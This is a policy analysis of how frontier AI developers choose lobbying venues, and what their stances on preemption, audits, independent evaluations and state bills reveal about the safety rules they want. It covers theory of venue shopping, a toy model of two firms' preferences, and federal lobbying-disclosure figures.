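# Where AI Companies Lobby and What It Shows About the Safety Rules They Want

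## Who makes the rules for advanced AI

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models lobby the governments that might regulate them. They hire lobbyists, write letters on bills, answer agencies' requests for comment, spend money on elections and send staff to the committees that write technical standards. Much of this work concerns safety rules, which aim to prevent the gravest harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

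No single body makes the rules for advanced AI. Congress has passed no general AI safety law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI safety laws, the White House has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, and the European Union (EU) regulates developers that sell their models there. Each is a venue, a body that can make or block a rule, and a company can choose which ones to lobby.

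AI developers often say they welcome regulation, and one way to check what they mean is to look at where they lobby and which proposals they back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for government licensing of powerful models in 2023. A general call for regulation commits a company to nothing, but backing a specific proposal commits it to a good deal more, because the proposal states a duty and the venue has known powers to enforce it.

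The disagreement is also narrower than the public argument suggests. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, six of them state bills, and found that all nine require developers to write a safety framework (their own plan for finding and reducing severe risks), publish it, assess their models' risks and mitigate them. The most demanding state proposals have failed. The current disputes are about which companies the duties cover, who checks on those companies, and whether states may go further than Congress.

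### Which companies count as frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. Most legislators use computing power instead because they can measure it. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's main AI safety law as archived online by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

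The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the same computing threshold but sorts companies by AI development spending and revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the "large" tier starts at $1 billion of spending over three years, with revenue above $50 million. The "very large" tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its AI Office can also apply them to individual smaller models.

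These computing thresholds determine which companies must comply. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the EU's threshold and California's. By that count, SB 53 would cover two companies. But these are outside estimates, and California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning, so the true list may be longer, and the legal status of some frontier companies may be unclear.

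The lobbying record centers on six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (which makes Gemini), Meta (which owns Facebook), Microsoft, and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). CSIS names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that gave lawmakers their views on all the frameworks it studied. It attributes this to the small number of firms that can afford to train advanced models.

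### The venues and their powers

| Venue | What it can impose | How fast it acts | Who gets heard | Public trace of lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislatures and governors | Binding duties and fines; a governor can veto | Months | Bill sponsors, advocacy groups, companies, trade associations | Letters on bills, bill analyses, successive amendments, state lobbying registers |
| Congress | Binding national duties; displacement of state law | Years, if at all | Companies, trade associations, advocacy groups, state officials | Quarterly lobbying reports, testimony, election spending records |
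| White House and federal agencies | Export controls, funding conditions, lawsuits, and rules within powers Congress has granted | Days for an order, months or years for a rule | People with access to officials; anyone, when an agency asks for comments | Comment filings; few records of private meetings |
| Standards bodies | Nothing directly; laws and contracts borrow their texts | Often years | Committee members, many of them company employees | Some membership lists and drafts |
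| European Union | Binding duties and fines for developers that sell there | Years for a law, months for guidance | Companies, member states, academics, advocacy groups | EU lobbying register, consultation responses, lists of signatories |
| Other governments | National laws; so far, mostly voluntary pledges on frontier safety | Weeks for a pledge, years for a law | Companies and experts whom the government invites | Signed pledges and little else |

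States are the busiest venue. The law firm Goodwin reported in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) that statehouses were considering more than 1,500 AI bills this year, after 150 became law in 2025. California's SB 53 went from introduction to law in under nine months, based on the dates in Plural Policy's bill tracker entry, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Governors matter as much as legislators, because a company that loses a vote in the legislature can still lobby the governor. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a far stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, and the final version replaced an earlier version's training-cost test with California's revenue test.

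State bills are well documented. One California Legislature analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. Another lists amendments that removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Documents like these show what changed and when, but seldom who asked for the change.

Only Congress can impose one set of duties on the whole country and override the states' rules in the same law. So far it has done neither. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to stop states from regulating AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House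 on July 23, and it was referred to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Bills that have not passed die when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, in a House that Democrats will control.

The executive branch moves fastest. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export control directive, which needed no vote, to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS lists no such agreement with Meta. The White House also lobbies on state AI bills, according to *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

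Courts can block rules too, and lawsuits leave a fuller public record than meetings do. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge ruled, with a lighter one based on notifying consumers. The timing does not prove that the suits led to the change.

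Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization cannot force anyone to follow their standards, so their influence comes through laws that refer to them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act contains a similar duty. The people who draft standards today may therefore help determine what developers must do to comply in a few years.

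The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they meet the Act, so companies had a second text to argue over after the law had passed. Other governments have mostly asked for voluntary commitments. In Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies signed safety commitments that CSIS ranks among the lightest of the frameworks it compared.

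Some of the same people help shape AI rules in California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill, and was vice chair of another of the Code's groups. They bring their arguments with them, so an idea that fails in Sacramento can turn up in Brussels within months.

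### Preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), judges infer it when federal rules leave no room for state ones, when nobody could obey both federal and state law, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals.

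California generally gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company that sells the same model in both states must run two procedures or meet New York's deadline everywhere. If Congress set a national deadline of 15 days and barred states from setting their own, that deadline would be a ceiling, and New York's rule would no longer apply. If Congress instead made 15 days a floor, New York would keep its 72 hours, and the federal deadline would change the rule only in states with a slower deadline or none.

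Differences among state laws matter to a developer because it trains one model and sells it nationwide. It will not train a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest state can end up setting its practice everywhere. Complying with differing laws costs money even when none of them is harsh, and companies usually give this cost as their reason for wanting a national law. A national law may also appeal to them because it may demand less than the strictest state does. Both motives lead companies to ask for federal preemption of state laws, but the wording of a proposal helps to separate them. A strict national standard would replace the differing state laws without weakening the requirements, while a lax one would also weaken them.

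In the long-running general debate over preemption, supporters cite uniform rules and federal expertise, while opponents cite state experiments and legislators who answer to voters closer to home. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress in June to drop preemption from the plan.

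The president cannot override state AI laws by executive order alone. A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), thought it far from certain that this approach would succeed in court. The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC responded that the agency lacks this authority. Meanwhile, states have kept legislating on AI.

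In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets of this restriction. By November 19, Trahan was calling for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast.

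### Compliance audits and independent evaluations

Several of the sharpest disputes are over outside checks on developers, and the term "third-party audit" can mean two different things. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its published safety plan and the law's disclosure requirements. In an independent evaluation, an outsider tests how dangerous the model is, regardless of the plan.

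Suppose a developer promises in its plan to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit. The auditor reads the records, interviews staff and confirms that the company kept its promise. The evaluator questions the model directly and may conclude that the test was too easy or the limit too high, so the same developer could pass the audit and fail the evaluation.

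SB 53 leaves the content of a safety plan to the company. Developers must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the law prescribes no particular standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An audit against such a plan cannot hold the company to a stricter standard than the plan sets.

California and New York require neither kind of check and only ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor decides whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* would require an independent evaluation of a large developer's models for each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Anthropic reportedly broke with other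 technology companies over this bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers. Very large ones would also have to keep a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

People use terms like "audit" and "evaluation" loosely enough to mislead. CSIS counts Illinois among the states that mandate third-party evaluations, though the state mandates a compliance audit. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for a broad inspection that includes checking a company's claims and judging its practices against outside standards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates a compliance review from an "adequacy review," which examines whether the company's safety plan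 is good enough. The duty in a bill's text is the reliable guide to what it requires, whatever its sponsors or critics call that duty.

A company can have legitimate reasons to prefer an audit to an outside evaluation. Evaluators may need deep access to unreleased models, and outsiders with access can leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An accounting firm could do a basic compliance review, but few organizations can competently test a frontier model for weapons knowledge. But an audit also spares the company a second opinion on whether its model is safe to release, which was the issue in dispute in Europe. The EU's Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies argued that even this went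 beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework."

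## What a choice of venue can reveal

A company may lobby Congress because it wants uniform rules or because it wants weaker ones. Political scientists and lawyers have studied choices like this for decades, mostly in disputes over forests, car exhaust and food labels. Their work helps show when a choice of venue is good evidence of what a lobbyist wants.

### Shopping for a venue

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory of venue shopping in a 1993 book. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on their work, Cairney (2011) explains that many policies stay the same for years because a small circle of officials and interest groups agrees on what the problem is and keeps everyone else out, often by presenting the subject as dull or technical. Outside groups that fail to persuade the officials look for another body with power over the same question,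 such as a court or a legislative committee, whose members may see the matter differently.

A local venue can matter nationally. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, point to US welfare reform, in which the states moved first, and to the tobacco settlement, which grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. In each case, others copied the idea and national change followed. A company therefore has reason to fight a bill even in a state where it does little business.

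Lobbyists calculate less than this account implies. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle (2003) found that Canadian forest campaigners often chose venues by experiment. They also chose venues that suited their organization and identity, and sometimes moved because they had come to understand the problem differently. Companies probably behave similarly. One with a large Washington office and nobody in Albany will tend to prefer federal solutions.

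Lobbyists also go where lawmakers are already working on their issue. *Shopping in the political arena* surveyed charter school advocates and found that agreement with the lawmakers mattered, but most advocates were also drawn to any venue already active on the issue, and their resources limited how many venues they could cover. A bill moving through Sacramento is therefore enough to explain a burst of AI lobbying there.

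Lobbyists may also try to keep a question out of a venue they dislike. *The "Mouse That Roared"* (Pralle, 2006), a study of Canadian towns that restricted lawn pesticides, shows that this can go wrong. Preemption keeps a question out of state legislatures by statute.

### Legislature or agency

Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2005), in *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?*, asked what a legislature can learn from the mere fact that a lobbyist has approached it. Their mathematical model has an interest group, an agency and a legislature. The group and the agency know the facts about a policy problem. The legislature does not, but it can find out by holding hearings, which uses up resources. The group first chooses whether to take its case to the legislature, to the agency or to nobody. If it goes to nobody, the existing policy stands. If it goes to the agency, the agency sets the policy it prefers. If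 it goes to the legislature, the legislature decides whether to hold hearings and then sets the policy itself.

In one numerical example, the facts justify a policy change of size 1 four times out of five and a change of size 2 one time in five. The change may be up or down, and the legislature needs hearings to learn which. The group wants exactly the change the facts justify. The agency only makes changes of size 1, while an informed legislature makes nine-tenths of the change the group wants. So the group takes small problems to the agency, which makes the full change, and big ones to the legislature, which makes a change of 1.8 where the agency would make a change of 1.

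The legislature can infer that a visit from the lobbyist means the problem is big. Hearings are then worth holding, because they bring a loss of 2 on the model's scale, compared with 3.24 for leaving a big problem alone. Without the agency, the group would gain from bringing every problem, large or small, to a legislature that held hearings. The average loss from ignoring a problem would be only about 1.3, so the legislature would not hold hearings. The legislature can learn from the visit only because the lobbyist could have gone to the agency instead.

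In the version of the model where the legislature informs itself, the group goes there because it expects the legislature's own preferences to suit it. A company that gets the bill it wanted from Congress may therefore have picked a friendly venue without controlling anybody.

The model fits AI loosely in one respect: its group picks a single venue, while a frontier developer can afford to lobby many at once. Boehmke and colleagues suggest that a group lobbies in two places because it is unsure which will act. When a company has staff in every venue, where it lobbies reveals little, so the evidence has to come from its positions on particular texts.

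### When industries went to Congress

Companies that oppose regulation often end up asking for it. In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, DeShazo and Freeman (2007) use the term "defensive preemption" for when an industry facing costly, inconsistent state rules asks for a uniform federal rule to displace them. They build on Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who argued in 1985 that two industries helped bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws. In DeShazo and Freeman's retelling, carmakers and soft coal producers wanted federal standards because state laws were inconsistent and getting stricter.

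The carmakers' story is the best known. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, over the industry's opposition. After losing, the industry argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. It called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, with a waiver for California. Manufacturers argued at the 1967 hearings that the nature of car production required a single standard, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

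The federal government applied California's existing emissions standards nationwide for 1968 models, according to an encyclopedia entry, *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. Automakers therefore did not get a lenient federal standard.

Food makers also lobbied Congress, with mixed results. In the late 1980s, when many states were considering nutrition labeling bills, manufacturers sought a federal law to preempt them. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Less than a month after Vermont's 2014 labeling law for genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry objected more to the substance of Vermont's rule, and the prospect of other states copying it, than to one state having a different rule.

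An industry's appeal to Congress can lead to a rule as strict as the leading state's or to a much weaker one, so the appeal alone does not show which the industry wanted.

Frontier developers and safety advocates both want a federal law, but that does not guarantee one. When DeShazo and Freeman wrote, states were capping power plant emissions and regulating tailpipes. Industry wanted relief from these rules, environmental groups thought them inadequate, and both turned to Congress. DeShazo and Freeman called this convergence the "regulatory sweet spot" and expected federal climate legislation soon, probably with a cap on total emissions and a market in permits. Seven years later, Congress had still not acted. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) explained that most states relied on coal or gas for electricity and would have lost out for years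 under such a law.

### Why a large firm might like a costly rule

A company may support a strict rule because the rule hurts its competitors more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a law requires every developer to run a compliance office costing $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the office, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of firms that lobby for climate rules, has a model in which low-cost firms prefer regulation, and firms under pressure from imports may want it to be strict if the costs fall unevenly enough.

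Johnston uses the same logic to explain the Clean Air Act of 1970. Heavily industrialized states were already regulating their own pollution, and Johnston argues that their industries and workers supported federal minimum standards because these also bound cleaner, less developed states that were competing for factories. These industries wanted a floor, whereas the carmakers had wanted a ceiling on what states could do. An AI company's choice between the two can show whether it is more concerned about competitors under lighter rules, which a floor would raise, or states with heavier rules, which a ceiling would limit.

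The AI market seems suited to such tactics. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the most capable models are expensive to train but cheap to run, which favors a few large producers. They warned that those producers might use "strategic lobbying" to keep new firms out, and that concentration could increase regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

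This argument has limits, because concentrated interests do not always win. From 1969 to 1973, Congress passed environmental laws that imposed heavy costs on industry for benefits spread thinly over the public. Schroeder (1998), in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, reports that many legal scholars took these laws as a refutation of interest-group theory. One of them, Daniel Farber, attributed the laws to a "republican moment," a period when broad public movements argue about the common good and win. Schroeder thinks these scholars gave up on the theory too quickly, since it holds only that large, diffuse groups find it harder to organize, other things being equal. But he concedes that his own account does not explain why industry failed to stop the laws.

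Capture is also harder to argue in the case of AI, because California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue and so do not apply to a start-up with $10 million. They could still burden a mid-sized rival more than a giant, and they will apply to a start-up that grows past the threshold. Capture is a more convincing explanation when a company has lobbied for a low threshold than for a high one.

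A self-interested company can back a good rule, so evidence about its motives does not settle whether the rule would make people safer. Vipra and Korinek themselves recommend that governments consider regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with safety standards among the requirements.

### Two firms and one federal bill

Suppose we could measure the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 0 to 10. Each firm has an ideal strictness, and its loss is the distance between that ideal and the actual rule, plus a penalty if it has to comply with state laws that differ. The state rules average 5, and their differences add 3 to each firm's loss. A federal bill would preempt them with a single rule at 4, which would remove the penalty.

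Firm A wants a weak rule, at 2. Under the state rules it loses 6, made up of 3 for their distance from the rule it wants and 3 for the patchwork. Under the federal bill it loses 2. Firm B wants a rule at 6, stricter than what the states have. It loses 4 under the state rules, 1 for distance and 3 for the patchwork, and 2 under the bill. Both firms support the bill, though A wants less regulation than the states impose and B wants more. An observer who saw only that both had lobbied in Washington could not tell which one wanted stricter rules.

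Changing the numbers separates them:

| Situation | A: loss under states | A: loss under bill | B: loss under states | B: loss under bill | Who backs the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States at 5, patchwork 3, bill at 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Both |
| Matching state laws (patchwork 0), bill at 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A only |
| Patchwork 3, weak bill at 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | A only |
| Patchwork 3, strict bill at 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | B only |

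If the states pass matching laws, as OpenAI has urged large states to do, the patchwork cost disappears and B prefers the state rules. B also prefers them, even with the patchwork in place, if the federal bill is weak enough. If the federal bill is very strict, the sides reverse and A defends states' rights.

With a patchwork cost of 3, A prefers any federal bill weaker than 8, and B prefers any bill stricter than 2. Both firms support a bill between 2 and 8, so their support doesn't reveal which kind of firm is speaking. To get a uniform rule, B will accept one up to three points weaker than the states' rules, a gap equal to the patchwork cost. A firm that sincerely wants strong rules can therefore end up supporting weaker ones than the states already have.

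Even inside that range, the firms differ over amendments. Raising the bill from 4 to 5, the level of the states, would increase A's loss from 2 to 3 and reduce B's from 2 to 1. If a senator proposes this, A will resist it and B will welcome it. A firm's request to amend a bill can therefore be better evidence of the rules it wants than its support for the bill.

Both firms care about the bill because it would preempt state rules. If it set a minimum of 4 instead of a maximum, the states would keep their differing rules at 5, and neither firm would gain anything.

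A firm therefore reveals its preference through its position on a specific text compared with the state baseline, meaning the duties that state law already imposes when the federal text is proposed. The example is simplified. Strictness has more than one dimension, since a bill can set demanding audit rules and not address liability. Firms also have different patchwork costs, and they seldom know how regulators will apply a text once it is law.

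### Other reasons for the same choice

A company that lobbies for a federal rule only because it wants uniformity should accept one as strict as the states' rules. If it keeps asking for a weaker one, uniformity doesn't fully explain its lobbying.

Expertise is another good reason to prefer federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins mention drugs and nuclear power as fields where Congress gathered technical knowledge in one place. A state agency may struggle to judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge is sound, while the federal government has testers at CAISI and access to classified information. A company with this concern should oppose state testing and support federal testing.

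Some companies may fear a particular government, usually a state such as California, whose legislature might pass a much harsher law next year, though it can also be the federal government. A developer that has watched the executive branch cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models with a single directive might reasonably want states to keep control of some of the rules.

Reputation gives companies a reason to take positions they care little about. Boehmke and colleagues note that a group may lobby a legislature to advertise its resources or to keep up a reputation for later. If an AI company presents itself as careful, its customers and recruits notice which bills it supports. Rivals' costs, discussed above, are another reason, and a company can easily have several of these motives at once.

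### Four tests

No outsider can see a company's ideal rule. Four comparisons narrow it down, though each has a weakness.

A company might oppose a requirement for independent evaluation in California on the grounds that testing belongs to the federal government. If it then asks Congress to leave evaluation out of the national law, its argument about the right level of government no longer holds up, and the likelier explanation is that it does not want the evaluation. If it supports the same requirement in Congress, its argument holds up. The requirement has to be the same in substance, since a federal bill may use the same word for something weaker.

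When several companies take positions on the same text, the wording, venue and chance of passage are the same for all of them, and their patchwork costs should be roughly similar. A split among them is therefore informative, while agreement may only mean that the text falls in the broad middle range where firms A and B agree. But companies can also split because of their business models. For example, a company that publishes its models for anyone to download would have particular trouble with a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, because it can't recall the copies.

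Continued support for a bill through the final vote is much stronger evidence that a company wants it than an early endorsement is. Suppose a federal bill at 10 would leave firm A with a loss of 8, which is 2 more than under the states' rules, and a letter of support would earn it goodwill worth 0.2. While passage is a long shot, the letter might raise the bill's chances by one percentage point, for an expected loss of 0.02, so A signs. When the vote is close, the letter might raise them by 20 points, for an expected loss of 0.4, so A stops voicing support or raises technical objections to the drafting. Bills also change along the way, so a company that switches sides may be responding to an amendment. Checking for this requires comparing the dates of the drafts with the dates of the letters.

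A company's support for a safety rule is more convincing when the company would have to do something new, or when its support breaks with its trade association or annoys an official whose goodwill it needs. A company that has published a safety plan for years loses little by supporting a duty to publish one, and the duty may require change only from rivals that have not. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much a company stands to lose, and the company has every reason to exaggerate it.

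### A yardstick for comparing texts

Eight features cover most of what is in dispute, and they are better than a scale from 0 to 10 for applying these tests to real bills.

| Feature | Lighter version for a developer | Heavier version for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | The company writes its own plan and sets its own limits | The law says what the plan must achieve |
| Incident reports | Few kinds of incident, long deadline | Many kinds of incident, deadline in hours |
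| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report a breach of the law | Also contractors, and people who report dangers that break no law |
| Compliance audit | None, or the company describes its own use of outsiders | A regular audit by an outsider with access to records |
| Independent evaluation | At the company's discretion | Outsiders test the model on a schedule or before release |
| Liability | Modest fines for breaking the act | Large penalties, or victims can sue for harm |
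| Power to block a model | None | An official or the law itself can stop a release |
| Preemption | States may not add duties | States may go further |

Some of these features reveal more than others. Fu and Phillips-Robins surveyed the state bills on frontier models in September 2025 and found largely similar transparency duties and whistleblower protections, with no new liability for harm. A developer that endorses a published plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection is agreeing to what nearly everyone proposes. Disagreements are more likely over audits, independent evaluation, liability and the power to block a model. New York's bill, as it stood then, went well beyond transparency because it would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents.

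Preemption works differently from the other seven features because it determines whether they are minimums or maximums.

It makes little sense to add the eight features into a single score, because a bill that gains an audit and loses liability is not clearly stricter. It is more useful to check whether each feature is stronger or weaker than the state baseline on the day the company took its position. The date matters because the baseline changes. In early 2025 no state had a safety law for frontier developers, so a federal bill that required only a published plan would have added a duty. Today the same bill with broad preemption would cancel the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

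## What lobbying registers show

Most of the dollar figures that journalists quote about AI lobbying come from one federal form, which companies file every quarter and anyone can read in a Senate database. The form is good evidence of how much a company spends in Washington and on which subjects, but it gives little indication of which safety rules the company wants.

### Who must file, and what they report

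The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid contact with members of Congress, their staff and senior officials in the executive branch. A person becomes a lobbyist for a client by making more than one such contact and spending at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. An organization that employs a lobbyist must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Once registered, both must file a report, the LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter.

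The one-fifth rule leaves out some influential people. A chief executive who meets the president and three senators in a quarter but spends the rest of it running the company is not a lobbyist under the Act. The Act also exempts testimony to committees and written comments that an agency has publicly invited.

A company's LD-2 report gives its total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The total covers lobbyists' pay, overhead, research done to prepare for meetings, and fees to outside firms. The report also lists broad issue areas, the specific issues within each (with bill numbers where practical), the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It names the Senate or the Commerce Department, for example, but not the individual senator or official.

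### What the reports leave out

The most important omission from an LD-2, the quarterly federal lobbying report, is which side the company took. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that OpenAI and Google pushed for the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, part of a large budget bill, and that Anthropic opposed it. An LD-2 that listed the budget bill would look the same from any of the three companies.

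The reports also don't divide spending by issue or bill. If a company spends $2 million in a quarter and lists ten issues, its spending on AI safety rules could be almost none of that or almost all of it. This affects the best-known totals. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. It added up the fees on every filing that mentioned a term such as "machine learning," "robotics" or "autonomous vehicles," so a fee for lobbying on taxes and AI together counts in full. That makes the total too high, but it also leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists.

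Advisers who never register don't appear in lobbying registers. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defense AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose those fees.

The Act's definition of lobbying leaves out work in state capitals and advertising that urges the public to call Congress, but a company may instead use the tax code's definition, which counts both. The company marks its choice on the form, though press tallies rarely mention which method it used.

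Election money is separate from lobbying spending and much larger. AI developers, executives and investors have given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### Counting the same money twice

If a company pays its own lobbyists $1.2 million in a quarter and outside firms another $400,000, its LD-2 should report $1.6 million. The outside firms file their own reports, which list the same $400,000 as income. Adding up all the reports counts that $400,000 twice and gives a total of $2 million.

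LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* shows that in 2025 firms reported $2.81 billion in fees, and organizations that lobby for themselves reported $3.34 billion. Adding the two totals would give $6.16 billion, a large overestimate compared with the $5.33 billion LegiList gets by counting only the larger figure for each organization.

Published figures for Anthropic appear to have this problem. The Washington Examiner puts the company's lobbying at just over $5.1 million from 2023 through 2025, including $210,000 in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.1 million for 2025, which would leave about $1.8 million for 2024. But the Examiner also found that spending rose every quarter during 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) puts the first quarter of 2025 at only $360,000. Four quarters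 below that level would total less than $1.44 million. The Examiner must be counting something that Axios does not, most likely outside firms' fees.

A second problem is that large companies file under several names. Google's lobbying appears under Google Client Services LLC, Google LLC and Google Cloud, and OpenAI's appears under two companies. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, also puts Microsoft at about $3 million, compared with $2.69 million in Axios. The higher figures probably include affiliated businesses or outside fees. Either source can be reasonable to use, but a Google figure from one is not comparable with an Anthropic figure from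 the other.

### The figures

Axios compiled most of the quarterly figures below from the companies' filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives exact second-quarter amounts and the changes since the first quarter. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated from these. For Google, Meta and Microsoft, the 2025 column shows third-quarter figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

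| Company | One quarter of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.36 million (Q1) | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million (Q1) | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Google | $3.6 million (Q3) | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | $6.5 million |
| Meta | $5.8 million (Q3) | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
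| Microsoft | $2.0 million (Q3) | about $2.4 million | $2.69 million | about $5 million |

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose more than fivefold in fifteen months and OpenAI's roughly doubled. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, according to a Financial Times report summarized in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta still spent nearly twice as much in the second quarter as Anthropic and OpenAI together.

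xAI has no line of its own in these counts. Issue One lists $190,000 in the second quarter for X, the social network that Musk merged with xAI in 2025.

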